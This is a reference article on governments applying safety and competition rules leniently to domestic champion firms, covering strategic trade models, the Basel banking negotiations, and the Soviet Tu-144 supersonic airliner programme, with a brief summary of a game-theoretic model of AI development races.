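# Regulatory leniency toward national champions in international technology rivalry

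## What counts as leniency toward a national champion

Regulatory leniency toward a national champion means applying safety or competition rules more gently to a domestic firm because it is competing with a foreign rival. The usual justification is a race argument, the claim that a government should spare a domestic firm a rule because the rule would let a foreign rival win. The cases below come from four rivalries: the supersonic airliner race between the Soviet Tu-144 and its Western competitors, Boeing's contest with Airbus, the American dispute over the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, and the competition between American and Chinese AI developers.

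Leniency toward a national champion is easier to allege than to prove, because a regulator may go easy on a firm for reasons other than international rivalry, such as lobbying, a recession, or a sincere belief that the rule is bad.

### Who is a national champion

A national champion is a firm whose success against foreign competitors a government treats as a national interest, whether or not the state owns it. Some other definitions include state support. Bill Baer, a competition specialist at the Brookings Institution, describes a large corporation that receives such support in the hope that it will compete better abroad, and he lists looser regulatory oversight among the kinds of support it may get, along with tax breaks and tariffs on its competitors. The definition used here depends only on how the government regards the firm, because a definition that included leniency would assume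 that champions receive it.

Sometimes national champion status is formal. A background note in the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009) describes how the British government bought the country's fourteen largest steel companies in 1967 to create the British Steel Corporation. A government can also designate whole sectors. The EEAG's *Economic Nationalism* describes a 2003 French decree that required prior approval for foreign investment in a list of sectors, including cryptology and casinos.

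Informal champion status is less well documented. In 2006 the Italian government pressed Telecom Italia not to sell its mobile phone subsidiary, arguing that no other mobile operator in the country was Italian-owned. In March 2018 the US government blocked the chipmaker Broadcom from merging with its competitor Qualcomm. According to the MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Compete Against the New Breed of National Champions*, the presumption was that the merger would have let China's Huawei dominate 5G mobile networks. The article calls Huawei a champion, but Qualcomm also meets the definition above, because Washington had made the company's position against a Chinese rival a matter of national security.

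### The forms leniency takes

A regulator is lenient when it treats a firm more gently than expected from the written rule, the views of its own technical staff, or its treatment of comparable firms. Leniency has six main forms. The examples below only illustrate these forms, and some did not involve a foreign rival.

- A weaker rule. In April 1981 a cabinet task force proposed to drop bumper crash standards for cars in the United States, along with a rule that all cars meet high-altitude emission limits by 1984, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *US seeks letup to aid Detroit*.
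- An exemption. Governments can take a firm or a merger outside competition law altogether. The OECD's secretariat lists antitrust exemptions among the ordinary instruments of industrial policy.
- Approval over staff objections. In many jurisdictions the finance ministry may decide a merger case against the recommendation of the competition authority, according to the same OECD roundtable.
- Delay in acting on a known danger. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported in July 1980 that automatic crash protection in every car would save an estimated 9,000 more lives a year. The following April it put off the requirement for large cars by a year, a sequence that Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, set out for the Supreme Court.
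- A light penalty. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, pressed his Attorney General to negotiate a settlement that would spare the engineering company SNC-Lavalin a criminal conviction for bribery in Libya. The legal scholar Kevin Davis (2023), in *International Regulation of Law Enforcement*, examines the affair at length.
- The removal of another authority's power to act. In the United States the main instrument is federal pre-emption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. A milder version moves a decision upward within one government: President Donald Trump (2025), in *Executive Order 14209*, provided that no foreign-bribery case should go forward under new guidelines without specific authorisation from the Attorney General.

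Weaker rules and the removal of regulators' powers are the easiest of these forms of leniency to overlook, because afterward the firm complies with every rule that still applies to it and its record shows no violations.

### Industrial support and regulatory capture

Industrial support is help that leaves the rules in place, such as subsidies, loans, export promotion and government purchases. It is narrower than industrial policy, which the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Pro-competitive Industrial Policy* (2024) defines as government intervention intended to improve the performance of key sectors. In the CHIPS Act of 2022, for example, Congress provided $52.7 billion for semiconductor research, manufacturing and training, largely out of concern about China. Baer stresses that Washington did not relax merger enforcement at the same time, and says that antitrust enforcement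 under President Biden ran at or near record levels.

Governments often offer support and regulatory relief together. In a statement on 6 April 1981, President Ronald Reagan proposed supporting the American car industry by spending about $100 million more on government vehicles that fiscal year (Reagan Library, 1981). He also proposed regulatory relief through cuts to safety and emission rules, which he estimated would save industry and consumers more than $9 billion over five years. Counting the whole package as favouritism obscures which part concerned the rules. A government that has put money into a firm may have a motive to regulate it leniently, and economists have formally modelled such motives, but having a motive does not prove that the government did so.

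Regulatory capture is a regulator's habit of serving the industry it oversees, and it can arise without any foreign rival. Carpenter and Moss (2013) add that the favouritism must be consistent or repeated, so a single favour in a trade crisis does not qualify. AT&T is a closer case, because for much of the twentieth century American authorities let it run the telephone system as a regulated monopoly, on the ground that it provided universal service. Baer cites the historian Richard John, who argues that a long public relations campaign by the company hid the political manoeuvring behind its dominance. Whether or not AT&T had captured its regulators in the strict sense, the justification for protecting it did not depend on a foreign competitor.

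Observers can attribute the same decision to foreign competition or to an industry's influence at home. Reagan presented his package of regulatory relief for carmakers as a way to restore competitiveness with other nations. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *Auto Safety in Jeopardy*, saw the rollback as proof that the chairman of General Motors was "running Washington" on vehicle law. If Nader was right, American carmakers would have won the relief even in a market closed to Japanese cars.

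### A three-part test

To separate these explanations, the following sections apply a test that is this reference's own and has no standing in the literature. A case counts as leniency toward a national champion when it has:

1. a benchmark, which may be a written rule, the advice of the regulator's staff, or the treatment of comparable firms;
2. treatment of the domestic firm that is gentler than that benchmark;
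3. evidence that foreign rivalry explains the difference.

Written rules are the firmest benchmark for leniency, and a repealed rule can still serve as one. In *State Farm*, Justice White held that an agency rescinding a safety standard must give a reasoned analysis for the change, beyond what would be required if it had never acted, because the old rule reflected the agency's informed judgement. A departure from a rule can still be justified, since rules can be foolish, so the test can identify leniency without settling whether it did harm.

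Comparable firms are a less reliable benchmark. Davis distinguishes under-enforcement, where a state fails to act against domestic firms that harm foreigners, from discriminatory enforcement, where it burdens foreign firms more heavily than their domestic competitors. He shows that discriminatory enforcement is hard to establish. Suppose the foreign firms in a country are larger than the domestic ones, more law-abiding and less often run by their owners. A sensible regulator might inspect them less and fine them more. Testing for unequal treatment would require comparing them with large, law-abiding domestic firms that are not run by their owners, and there may not be any.

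Most accusations fail on the third part, and research on capture has met the same obstacle. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, report that scholars have had substantial difficulty showing that capture exists in a given case, even after generations of work correlating agency decisions with outside influences. Three kinds of evidence can help show that rivalry was the cause.

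The most direct evidence is a stated reason. Davis notes that evidence of intention can substitute for harder proof of what an enforcement policy does. But officials have reasons to misstate their motives. A state that has promised other states even-handed enforcement gains by hiding favouritism, so silence about rivals proves little. A politician serving a domestic lobby may prefer to cite the national interest, and the EEAG suspects that private rent-seeking lies behind many measures that governments defend as benefiting their citizens. A stated reason is the strongest evidence when it comes from the official who took the decision and when giving it went against that official's interests.

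Timing is weaker evidence. If a regulator softens a rule just after a foreign competitor launches a product or takes market share, rivalry could explain the change, but so could other events that year.

The EEAG's example of economic nationalism is a government that brings an antitrust case against a foreign-owned firm while being lenient with domestic monopolies. That pattern shows that the government favours firms by nationality, but not that technology rivalry is the reason. Comparing the national champion with domestic firms that face no foreign rival tests for that. If the regulator is equally lenient with those firms, capture or a general preference for deregulation is the better explanation.

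The American pause in foreign-bribery enforcement is nearly a textbook case of leniency. The benchmark was the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 as prosecutors had been applying it. In February 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General to open no new investigations or enforcement actions under the Act for 180 days, apart from individual exceptions. He justified this in the order by stating that enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness and, therefore, national security." The United States is also party to the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997), under which considerations of national economic interest, such as the one Trump gave, must not influence bribery investigations and prosecutions.

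Trump, however, treated American companies in general as champions and named no particular foreign rival. Kohn, writing on New York University's compliance and enforcement blog, also disputes the premise that American enforcement unfairly singles out American companies. If he is right, the rivalry argument for the pause was mistaken, but it was still the reason given. The pause has since ended, with the Justice Department issuing new enforcement guidelines in June 2025, as the law firm Bradley (2025) reported.

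The SNC-Lavalin case fails on the third part. Canadian law, following the same convention, required prosecutors to disregard the national economic interest, and Prime Minister Trudeau sought gentler treatment than that rule allowed. But he feared that a conviction would bar the company from government contracts and cost thousands of jobs, and that fear can be explained without a foreign competitor.

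The American car rules of 1981 are harder to judge. In 1977 the Department of Transportation had required passive restraints, meaning airbags or automatic seatbelts, in large cars from model year 1982 and in all cars by 1984. In 1981 NHTSA delayed the requirement and then rescinded it, and the Supreme Court found that the agency had not adequately justified rescinding it. The 1977 requirement therefore provides a benchmark, and regulators then treated carmakers more gently.

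The evidence is mixed on whether rivalry with Japan motivated the rescission. Reagan spoke of the industry's competitive position "both here and abroad," and an American team flew to Tokyo to brief the Japanese government on the plan. The Congressional Research Service (1980) recorded that after the industry failed to win import restrictions, Congress turned to easing car regulations and to an import quota. Members evidently saw lighter rules and protection from Japan as alternative remedies for the same complaint. But NHTSA defended the rescission on different grounds. Carmakers now planned to meet the rule almost entirely with automatic belts, most of which owners could easily detach for good, and the agency thought the compliance cost of about $1 billion was too high for such an uncertain benefit. The standard also applied to imported cars, so rescinding it relieved Japanese carmakers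 too. In addition, Reagan had a Task Force on Regulatory Relief working across the government. Japanese competition probably contributed to the decision, but the record does not separate its influence from that of the recession or Reagan's general preference for fewer rules.

### Pressure on the firm and pressure on the regulator

Pressure from a foreign rival falls first on the firm. A company that is losing sales may rush a design, cut back testing or conceal a fault. Its regulator may not know, or may know and enforce the rule in full. Proof that foreign competition influenced a firm therefore does not prove that it influenced the regulator.

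The US International Trade Commission showed no leniency toward American carmakers in 1980, when it applied its statute as written despite complaints about foreign rivals. The carmakers lost $4.3 billion that year. The United Auto Workers asked the commission for relief from imports in June, and Ford followed in August. In November the commission found that imports were an important cause of the industry's problems but mattered less than the recession and other factors. Under the Trade Act, that finding ruled out import restrictions.

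The pressure reached a regulator three months later, when Transportation Secretary Drew Lewis reopened the passive-restraint rule, citing changed economic circumstances and the car industry's difficulties. Lewis oversaw the carmakers' safety regulator and also headed the task force that drew up the industry's rescue. Evidence that pressure reached a regulator has to come from the government, because a company's plea that a rule will hand the market to foreigners shows only what the company wanted. Such evidence can be a reason given in a rulemaking notice, an instruction from a minister, a memorandum in which staff record that a superior overruled them, or a change in who takes the decision.

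Even political pressure on a regulator does not always produce leniency. Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau pressed his Attorney General to help SNC-Lavalin avoid prosecution, but the prosecution went ahead, and the attempt threatened his government's survival.

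## Why a government can gain by going easy on its own firm

A government may relax a rule for a national champion because the firm has lobbied for it. It may also do so because, in some markets, relaxing the rule leaves the country as a whole better off, even after subtracting the harm that the rule would have prevented. Economists developed this argument from strategic trade theory, which studies government help for domestic firms in industries where a few large companies compete across borders.

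### From subsidies to lax standards

Brander and Spencer (1984), in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, try to explain why governments subsidise exports. In a fully competitive market, an export subsidy is a gift to foreign buyers. Their model instead has one domestic and one foreign firm, which make identical products and sell them only in a third country. The governments set any subsidies first, then each firm chooses its output, taking its rival's as given. With only two sellers, the price stays above the cost of making one more unit, so every extra sale brings a profit.

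A subsidy lowers the domestic firm's costs, so the firm produces more. That pushes down the price, and the foreign firm cuts back. The domestic firm's profit then rises by more than the subsidy costs the treasury. The firm could not get the same result by announcing a large production plan, because its rival would know the plan was too big to be profitable and would not believe it. Once the subsidy has lowered the firm's costs, the larger output is the profitable choice.

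The foreign government has the same incentive. If both subsidise, the two countries end up worse off than if neither had. Spencer and Brander reached the same conclusion about research subsidies in *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*.

Relaxing a rule also lowers a firm's costs. Barrett (1994), in *Strategic Environmental-Policy and International-Trade*, showed that a government may therefore gain by setting environmental standards so weak that preventing a little more pollution would cost less than the damage that pollution does. Withagen, Florax and Mulatu (2007), in *Optimal Environmental Policy Differentials in Open Economies under Emissions Constraints*, explain that his model has the same structure as Brander and Spencer's. The same reasoning applies to a safety rule if the cost of complying rises with each unit the firm makes.

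### A worked example

Suppose two firms from two countries sell in a third country at a price of 100 minus their total output. Each has a unit cost of 40, including 10 for complying with a safety rule. A firm's output is then (100 − 2 × its own unit cost + its rival's unit cost)/3, and its profit is its output squared. If a government waives the rule, its firm saves 10 per unit, but each unit does 11 of harm at home, so the rule prevents more harm than it costs. Each country's payoff is its firm's profit minus the harm.

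| | Home output | Home profit | Harm at home | Home payoff | Foreign payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rule | 20 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Home waives alone | 26.7 | 711.1 | 293.3 | 417.8 | 277.8 |
| Both waive | 23.3 | 544.4 | 256.7 | 287.8 | 287.8 |

The home government does better by waiving the rule whether the foreign government keeps it (417.8 against 400) or waives it (287.8 against 277.8). The foreign government faces the same figures. Both therefore waive the rule, and each country ends up with 287.8 instead of the 400 it would have had if both had kept it.

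The waiver benefits the country because the home firm has a foreign rival. If the home firm had the market to itself, the country's payoff would be 900 with the rule and 840 without it, so the government would keep the rule. Brander and Spencer likewise find that subsidising a firm with a world monopoly always leaves its country worse off.

When both governments waive the rule, the price falls from 60 to 53.3. Buyers in the third country gain about 289, while the two producing countries together lose about 224, much of which goes to those buyers. The rule therefore benefits the two producing countries, which would suffer the harm, but not the three countries taken together.

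The gain from waiving alone is also small. The waiver adds 311.1 to the firm's profit, and the firm sells 26.7 units, so the government gains from waiving alone only if the harm is below about 11.7 a unit. It would give up a rule whose benefits slightly exceed its costs, but keep one that prevented much greater harm at home. A government that counts only its own citizens would ignore harm abroad, so if all the harm fell on foreigners, its payoff would be the full 711.1.

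### Why waive a rule when a subsidy would do

A subsidy of 10 a unit would affect the firm in the same way as the waiver. The country would pay 10 a unit for the subsidy, while the waiver causes 11 a unit in harm, so the national payoff would be 444.4 with the subsidy and 417.8 with the waiver. Barrett also finds that weak standards improve competitiveness less efficiently than export or research subsidies.

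Governments cannot always choose the subsidy. Spencer (1988), in *Capital subsidies*, notes that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, then the main treaty on world trade, outlawed export subsidies for nearly everything except certain primary products, so governments rarely used them for manufactured goods. The review *International Trade and the Environment* similarly concludes that, in environmental policy in general, only constraints on a government's choice of policy can justify departing from the ideal rule.

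The cost of raising taxes can also change which option is better. Brander and Spencer warn that raising a dollar of public revenue may cost the economy more than a dollar. In the example, the waiver becomes the cheaper option once each unit of revenue costs more than 1.1 units to raise. A waiver also doesn't appear in the budget, which may make it easier to defend or hide. In theory, then, a government has the most to gain from relaxing safety rules when treaties or budgets rule out subsidies, and much less when it can subsidise its champion freely.

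### Where the result breaks down

The survey *Strategic Trade Policy* (1995) stresses that slight differences between models can lead to very different policy advice. The most important difference is whether firms compete by choosing quantities or by setting prices. Barrett finds that governments may gain from weak standards when firms compete on quantity, but from overly strict ones when they compete on price.

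An example with price-setting firms shows why. Suppose that the two products differ somewhat, and each firm sells 100 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Costs and harm are as before. With the rule in place, both firms charge 60, and each country's payoff is 800. If the home government waives the rule, its firm lowers its price to 54.7, and the foreign firm responds by cutting its price to 58.7. The home firm's profit rises to about 1,217, but the harm comes to about 543, which leaves the country with 674. The country would lose from the waiver even if the harm were only 9 a unit, which is less than the cost of complying with the rule. By lowering the home firm's costs, the waiver leads both firms to cut prices that a strict rule would keep up at the buyers' expense.

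*Strategic Environmental Policy and International Trade* (Ulph 1994) finds that, under price competition, governments set environmental policy too strictly if only they act strategically, and more so with emission standards than with emission taxes. But if firms also use research spending strategically and governments rely on taxes, the taxes end up too low. We therefore can't predict whether rivalry will make a regulator lenient or strict without knowing how its industry competes. Quantity competition probably better describes industries where firms must commit to factories and production plans years before they sell anything.

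The incentive for leniency is strongest in a country with a single champion. Brander and Spencer note that the case for a subsidy weakens as more domestic firms enter, because those firms also compete with one another.

Some compliance costs are the same however many units a firm sells, such as a safety test paid for once per design. Suppose the rule in the first example cost each firm a single payment of 200, the same total as before, instead of a charge on each unit. Each firm's unit cost would then be 30, and it would make 23.3 units with or without the rule, so a waiver would give the rival no reason to cut back. The waiver would save the country 200 but cause it about 257 of harm. It could still affect the competition if the one-off cost would otherwise keep the firm out of the market, or if meeting the rule took so long that a rival reached the market first.

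The firm may also bear some of the harm itself, since after an accident courts may award damages and customers may cancel orders. If it expects to pay the full 11 a unit, the waiver is worthless to it, because following the rule costs only 10. Even partial liability can remove the government's incentive to waive the rule. In the quantity example, waiving alone no longer benefits the country once the firm expects to bear more than about 6.1 of the 11. But a firm that underestimates its liability will still welcome the waiver, and its government may too.

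Buyers can remove the gain by refusing products that have not met a strict standard. The firm must then follow the rule even if its government waives it. A mild preference for certified products can also be enough. If buyers paid 0.7 less per unit for the home firm's product after the waiver, little more than 1 percent of the price, waiving would no longer pay. Such a small discount is enough only because the harm of 11 is already close to the limit of 11.7. But buyers often cannot judge safety themselves and rely on the home regulator's approval, so they will demand a discount only if they learn that the regulator has become lenient.

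Stricter rules can raise an exporter's profits. Withagen and colleagues study a country with a fixed cap on total emissions, where easing the burden on exporters means tightening it on other industries. For a class of these economies, they find that favouring exporters lowers both national welfare and the exporters' own profits.

### A race for a single prize

In the models so far, firms compete for market share, and a firm that falls behind still makes sales. In the worked example, the only country to keep its rule still earns 277.8. The incentives are different in a race where the first to finish takes everything.

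Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model such a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

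When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs the better chance of winning that comes from cutting safety against the greater risk of disaster if it wins. With n teams, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. Two teams with μ = 1 and enmity e = 1 each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams had half as much enmity, both would choose full safety.

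When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. It sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. It therefore takes every precaution if it is far enough ahead, but very few if a hated rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues find that the teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability.

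In the market-share example, a government compares the harm per unit with the profit from extra sales, and keeps the rule if the harm at home is large enough. In the single-prize race, teams may accept a high chance of a disaster that would ruin everyone, because they put little value on a future in which their rival wins. Under this model, someone using the race argument has to show that the lead is short, that a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster, and that cutting safety would bring a substantial gain in speed. If μ is large, skill decides the race and skimping on safety gains little.

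The players in this model are development teams, with no regulator above them. Applying it to governments requires assuming that each government sets its developers' level of safety and shares their enmity toward foreign rivals. The model therefore explains pressure on firms more directly than pressure on regulators. It is also disputed whether AI development is a winner-takes-all race.

### Evidence from banking regulators

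These models show that a government can gain from leniency, but real regulators may not make such calculations. Sturm and Ulph (2002) reviewed the research on trade and environmental policy and found that conventional models with well-informed, welfare-maximising governments give little reason to fear that trade will weaken environmental rules. Sturm and Ulph turned to politics and imperfect information for a better explanation.

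Banking offers unusually direct evidence. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets global banking standards by unanimous agreement. Its members are supposed to serve global financial stability and "not solely national interests." Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, examined whether regulators defended their own countries' largest banks.

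The committee negotiates in secret, so the researchers reconstructed regulators' positions mainly from leaks published by the trade magazine Risk.net. They covered all 30 major issues in two rounds of rule-making, Basel II and Basel III, and coded 172 positions taken by regulators from the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Japan and the European Union. They treated each country's largest bank by assets as its national champion and identified the bank's position from its published comments on the draft rules.

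Regulators opposed a proposal 36 times, and each time their national champion opposed it too. But they also accepted 83 proposals that their champions opposed. When a champion opposed a proposal more strongly than its foreign counterparts did, its regulator opposed it too in 28 of 36 cases. When the champions were equally opposed, regulators joined them in only 8 of 83 cases. This pattern fits strategic trade theory, which predicts that a regulator will resist a rule that would put its own champion at a disadvantage abroad.

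With controls for country and issue, each one-step increase in a champion's opposition to a proposal, on a five-point scale, made its regulator about 30 percentage points more likely to oppose it. The effect was 45 percentage points for proposals on which the champions disagreed.

Shared national circumstances might explain why banks and regulators agreed, so Haselmann and colleagues also used software to measure how favourably regulators talked about regulation in about 1,500 speeches given between 2009 and 2016. In the six months after the committee published a proposal that a national champion opposed, the champion's regulators became about 5 percent less likely to speak in favour of regulation. Their tone on unrelated subjects did not change. In October 2015 Andreas Dombret of Germany's Bundesbank called output floors "a reasonable approach." Output floors limit how far a bank can use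 its own risk models to reduce the capital it must hold. A year later he said that one of Germany's aims in the negotiations was to avoid them.

Haselmann and colleagues lean toward regulatory capture as the explanation. Regulators paid no attention to small banks, even in countries where small banks held a larger share of the market, and regulators who had worked at large banks for more than five years followed the champions most closely. Capture is compatible with foreign rivalry as an explanation. Capture could explain why regulators listened to the largest bank, and foreign rivalry could explain which of its complaints they took up.

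The evidence has limits. Only eight issues affected the champions unequally, so the most striking comparison rests on a small set of negotiations. The researchers counted a regulator as not opposed if they found no report of its position. They also studied how regulators bargained over future rules, which may differ from how regulators enforce existing ones.

A government's incentive to go easy on its own firm can also weaken the obvious remedy, an international agreement, as happened in the Basel negotiations. Because the committee needs unanimity, one regulator defending its champion can hold up a rule for everyone. Haselmann and colleagues found that the committee delayed, diluted or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals, and was much more likely to do so when the champions disagreed. One proposal would have required banks to hold capital equal to at least 5 percent of their total exposures,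 but the final minimum was 3 percent.

### Do governments favour domestic firms at all?

Yasheng Huang, an economist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, found signs that governments instead favour foreign firms. He analysed a World Bank survey from 2000, in which about 10,000 firms in 81 countries described how government treated them. According to his preliminary analysis, reported in the Wharton School's business journal, Knowledge at Wharton, foreign firms reported substantial regulatory advantages over the average domestic firm in areas such as taxes, licensing and labour law.

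Huang argued that foreign investors can take their money elsewhere, so a government may have to treat them better to attract the same investment. Rulers who want to keep control may also prefer foreign companies because they stay out of domestic politics. He cited a former legislator's estimate that foreign firms could enter 60 of China's 80 broad economic sectors, while private domestic firms could enter only 40.

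The survey recorded firms' opinions and overrepresented large foreign companies, which may be better managed and so have fewer complaints. Raymond Fisman, of Columbia Business School, asked whether foreign firms were simply large enough to negotiate better terms. He also suggested that foreign firms with expensive factories in a country might answer more like domestic firms because they could not easily leave.

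Huang found that foreign firms had an advantage only over domestic firms without political power. National champions rarely lack political power, so the result is less damaging to the theory of national champions than it first appears. It counts against a general assumption that governments favour firms because they are domestic. It fits well with the banking study, in which regulators defended the largest bank and ignored the small ones.

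### The dispute over a race to the bottom

Critics of free trade call it a race to the bottom when every government relaxes its rules to keep up with the others. *Domestic Regulation and International Trade* (2000), published by the Federalist Society, an American organisation of conservative and libertarian lawyers, rejects that description. It argues that many rules exist because a well-organised group profits from them at the public's expense. Foreign competition can make such rules too expensive to keep, and removing them then leaves the country better off.

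This objection is logically correct. If waiving the rule in the first worked example caused 4 of harm per unit, both countries would be better off if both governments waived it, with payoffs of about 451 each. Deregulation under foreign pressure would then be an improvement, but someone who saw only that rules were being removed could not distinguish it from a race to the bottom. The disagreement is about how much harm particular rules prevent. The article offers little evidence on this and acknowledges that it has not compared regulation with the real alternatives.

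The article also points out that companies often want regulation. Labour and environmental rules usually raise a firm's costs, but rules written for a single industry often protect its existing firms, for example through licences that keep out newcomers or technical standards that put imports at a disadvantage. A government can therefore favour its champion by making a rule stricter, which the three-part test would not count as leniency.

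## The supersonic airliner race: the Tu-144, Concorde and the cancelled American project

Three rival programmes to build a supersonic transport (SST), a passenger aircraft that cruises faster than sound, began in the early 1960s. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to develop Concorde together. President John F. Kennedy announced an American SST on 5 June 1963, the day after the airline Pan Am announced that it had reserved six Concordes. The Soviet Union began work on the Tupolev Tu-144 the following month. Governments paid for most of the development in all three programmes and treated the builders as national champions, but the programmes differed in who could refuse the aircraft.

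| | Soviet Union | Britain and France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Tupolev design bureau and a factory in Voronezh | British Aircraft Corporation and Aérospatiale | Boeing |
| Customer | Aeroflot, the state airline | British Airways and Air France, both state-owned | Airlines, mostly private |
| Certifying body | State aviation register | The two countries' civil aviation authorities | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
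| Who could end it | The party leadership and its ministers | Either government, at the risk of a lawsuit from the other | Congress, by refusing money |

### Who could refuse the Tu-144

In 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded an aircraft that would surpass the Anglo-French one, according to Publishers Weekly's review of Howard Moon's history *Soviet SST* (1989). FlightGlobal reports that the government told Tupolev in 1963 that its aircraft must fly before Concorde, even though work on Concorde had started earlier. Alexei Tupolev, who led the design team, could draw more than 1,000 specialists from other aviation programmes.

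The Tu-144 prototype first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. The Soviet government's 1963 decree had set 1968 as the year for the first flight. According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft was ready by mid-December and bad weather delayed it, so the late date is weaker evidence of haste than the wing. Engineers fitted a scaled version of the wing to a MiG-21 fighter to test its behaviour, but the results came too late for the prototype. The production aircraft, which later carried passengers, had a completely different wing.

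The Soviet state was owner, customer and inspector at once. The Ministry of Aviation Industry oversaw the design bureau and the factory, the Ministry of Civil Aviation oversaw Aeroflot, and the state aviation register issued the certificate. Officials who objected had no independent court, legislature or newspaper to turn to.

Even so, some Soviet officials refused the aircraft. Vasily Reshetnikov, who commanded the Soviet long-range bomber force, recalled in a 2004 memoir that Dmitry Ustinov, an ally of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the patron of the defence industries, tried to pass the Tu-144 to the military in the 1970s. Reshetnikov turned it down. The head of the navy accepted it without consulting anyone, but his aviation commander, Aleksandr Mironenko, talked Ustinov out of the idea. Reshetnikov was writing three decades later, and his account flatters him, but if it is accurate,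 a customer with enough standing of its own could refuse the aircraft.

Aeroflot accepted the Tu-144 but flew passengers on it only once a week, on a single route, although eight certified aircraft were available. By 1976 it was promoting a slower, cheaper airliner, the Ilyushin Il-86. Moon takes this as a sign that Aeroflot's managers had little confidence in the Tu-144's commercial future.

### The 1973 Paris crash

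On 3 June 1973 a Tu-144 broke up during a display at the Paris Air Show, killing its six crew and eight people in the village of Goussainville. Concorde had just completed its display without trouble. The New World's *The rise and fall of Concordski* recounts that the Soviet pilot, Mikhail Kozlov, had boasted to his Concorde counterpart, "Just wait until you see us fly."

Ilya Grinberg, a specialist in Soviet aviation at Buffalo State University, told CNN that the pilots overstressed the aircraft trying to put on a better show than Concorde. The aviation historians Yefim Gordon, Dmitriy Komissarov and Vladimir Rigmant write in their 2015 history of the aircraft that the crew had instructions to outdo Concorde by all means and departed from the approved flight plan. They add that an automatic system that would have prevented the fatal loads was not operating. On this account, rivalry contributed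 to the crash by influencing how the crew flew, which could have happened without any regulatory leniency.

Tupolev sources instead told FlightGlobal that the crew was avoiding a French Mirage fighter whose crew was taking photographs. An American television documentary presented the same theory in 1998, and Bell (1999) reposted its transcript. The original French account denied that the Mirage was there. A later official statement conceded that the fighter might have surprised the Tu-144's pilot, but maintained that there was no real risk of a collision. Grinberg dismisses the story as an attempt to divert attention from the pilots' manoeuvres.

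Two Soviet specialists blamed the aircraft. Iosif Fridlyander, an expert on aluminium alloys, argued that the design allowed too many flaws in the metal. Vadim Razumikhin, who later wrote about the programme, said the aircraft broke up under a load below its design limit. If they were right, the Tu-144 was unsafe before Kozlov took off, and earlier stress tests might have revealed the problem.

The official inquiry left the cause of the crash in dispute. According to the Polish publication nmt.waw.pl (2023), investigators found that the aircraft's systems had worked properly and identified no fault that could explain the crash. Klein, writing for the History channel, reports that Soviet and French inquests blamed the pilot and that the crash destroyed the flight recorder. According to FlightGlobal, no report appeared, while Moon describes a final report that was "remarkable more for what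 it omitted than what it included." The authorities may have announced conclusions without publishing the technical evidence.

Moon argues that both governments gained from clearing the aircraft, because France wanted permission to fly Concorde over Soviet territory. This shows a motive for a cover-up but doesn't prove there was one. Still, the only outside investigators with access to the wreckage came from France, which needed that permission from Moscow.

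### Failed tests and passenger flights

The crash set the programme back four years, according to CNN. The Tu-144 still began carrying mail and freight between Moscow and Alma-Ata, then the capital of Soviet Kazakhstan, on 26 December 1975. Concorde carried its first paying passengers a few weeks later.

The most serious known warnings came from two tests in 1976. Engineers at TsAGI, the Soviet Union's central aerodynamics institute, loaded a Tu-144 airframe until it failed at 70 percent of the design flight load, with cracks that ran for many metres. Later that year engineers repeatedly heated, cooled and pressurised a second airframe to reproduce the strain of supersonic flights, and it failed in a similar way. Fridlyander traced the problem to the manufacturing method. The factory machined large parts from single slabs of metal, some of them more than 19 metres long. These slabs could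 contain hidden flaws, and the structure had nothing to stop a crack from spreading.

There may have been an earlier warning. Polish sources reported a large crack in the prototype when it stopped in Warsaw after the 1971 Paris Air Show, but an Aeroflot spokesman denied any damage. Engineers eventually strengthened the airframe and changed the controls to prevent overstressing. It is unclear whether they finished this work before the aircraft carried passengers.

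The state register certified the Tu-144 on 29 October 1977, three days before its first passenger flight on 1 November, though FlightGlobal dates the certification to the day of the flight. The government had timed the service for the sixtieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, as officials pointed out in speeches at the airport. On the first flight, ceiling panels hung open, some toilets did not work and a broken ramp delayed departure by half an hour.

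Senior officials evidently did not rely on the certificate. Before every scheduled departure from Moscow, Alexei Tupolev and two deputy ministers, one from each aviation ministry, had to come to the airport, review the aircraft's condition and agree to release it. This check was stricter than those for ordinary airliners, but all three men belonged to organisations responsible for the programme's success.

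The pilot Aleksandr Larin gave an example of how that check could fail. He recalled that seven or eight systems had broken down before a flight in late January 1978, but officials let the aircraft leave because foreign journalists and dignitaries were on board and a cancellation would have been embarrassing. By the end of the flight, 22 to 24 systems had failed, and engineers on the ground feared that two of the three sets of landing gear would not come down. The gear did come down, and the aircraft landed safely. A Russian magazine published Larin's account in 2000, more than two decades later, so it relies on memory, but it is still the closest thing to direct evidence that Soviet officials set aside a safety concern to protect the country's reputation abroad.

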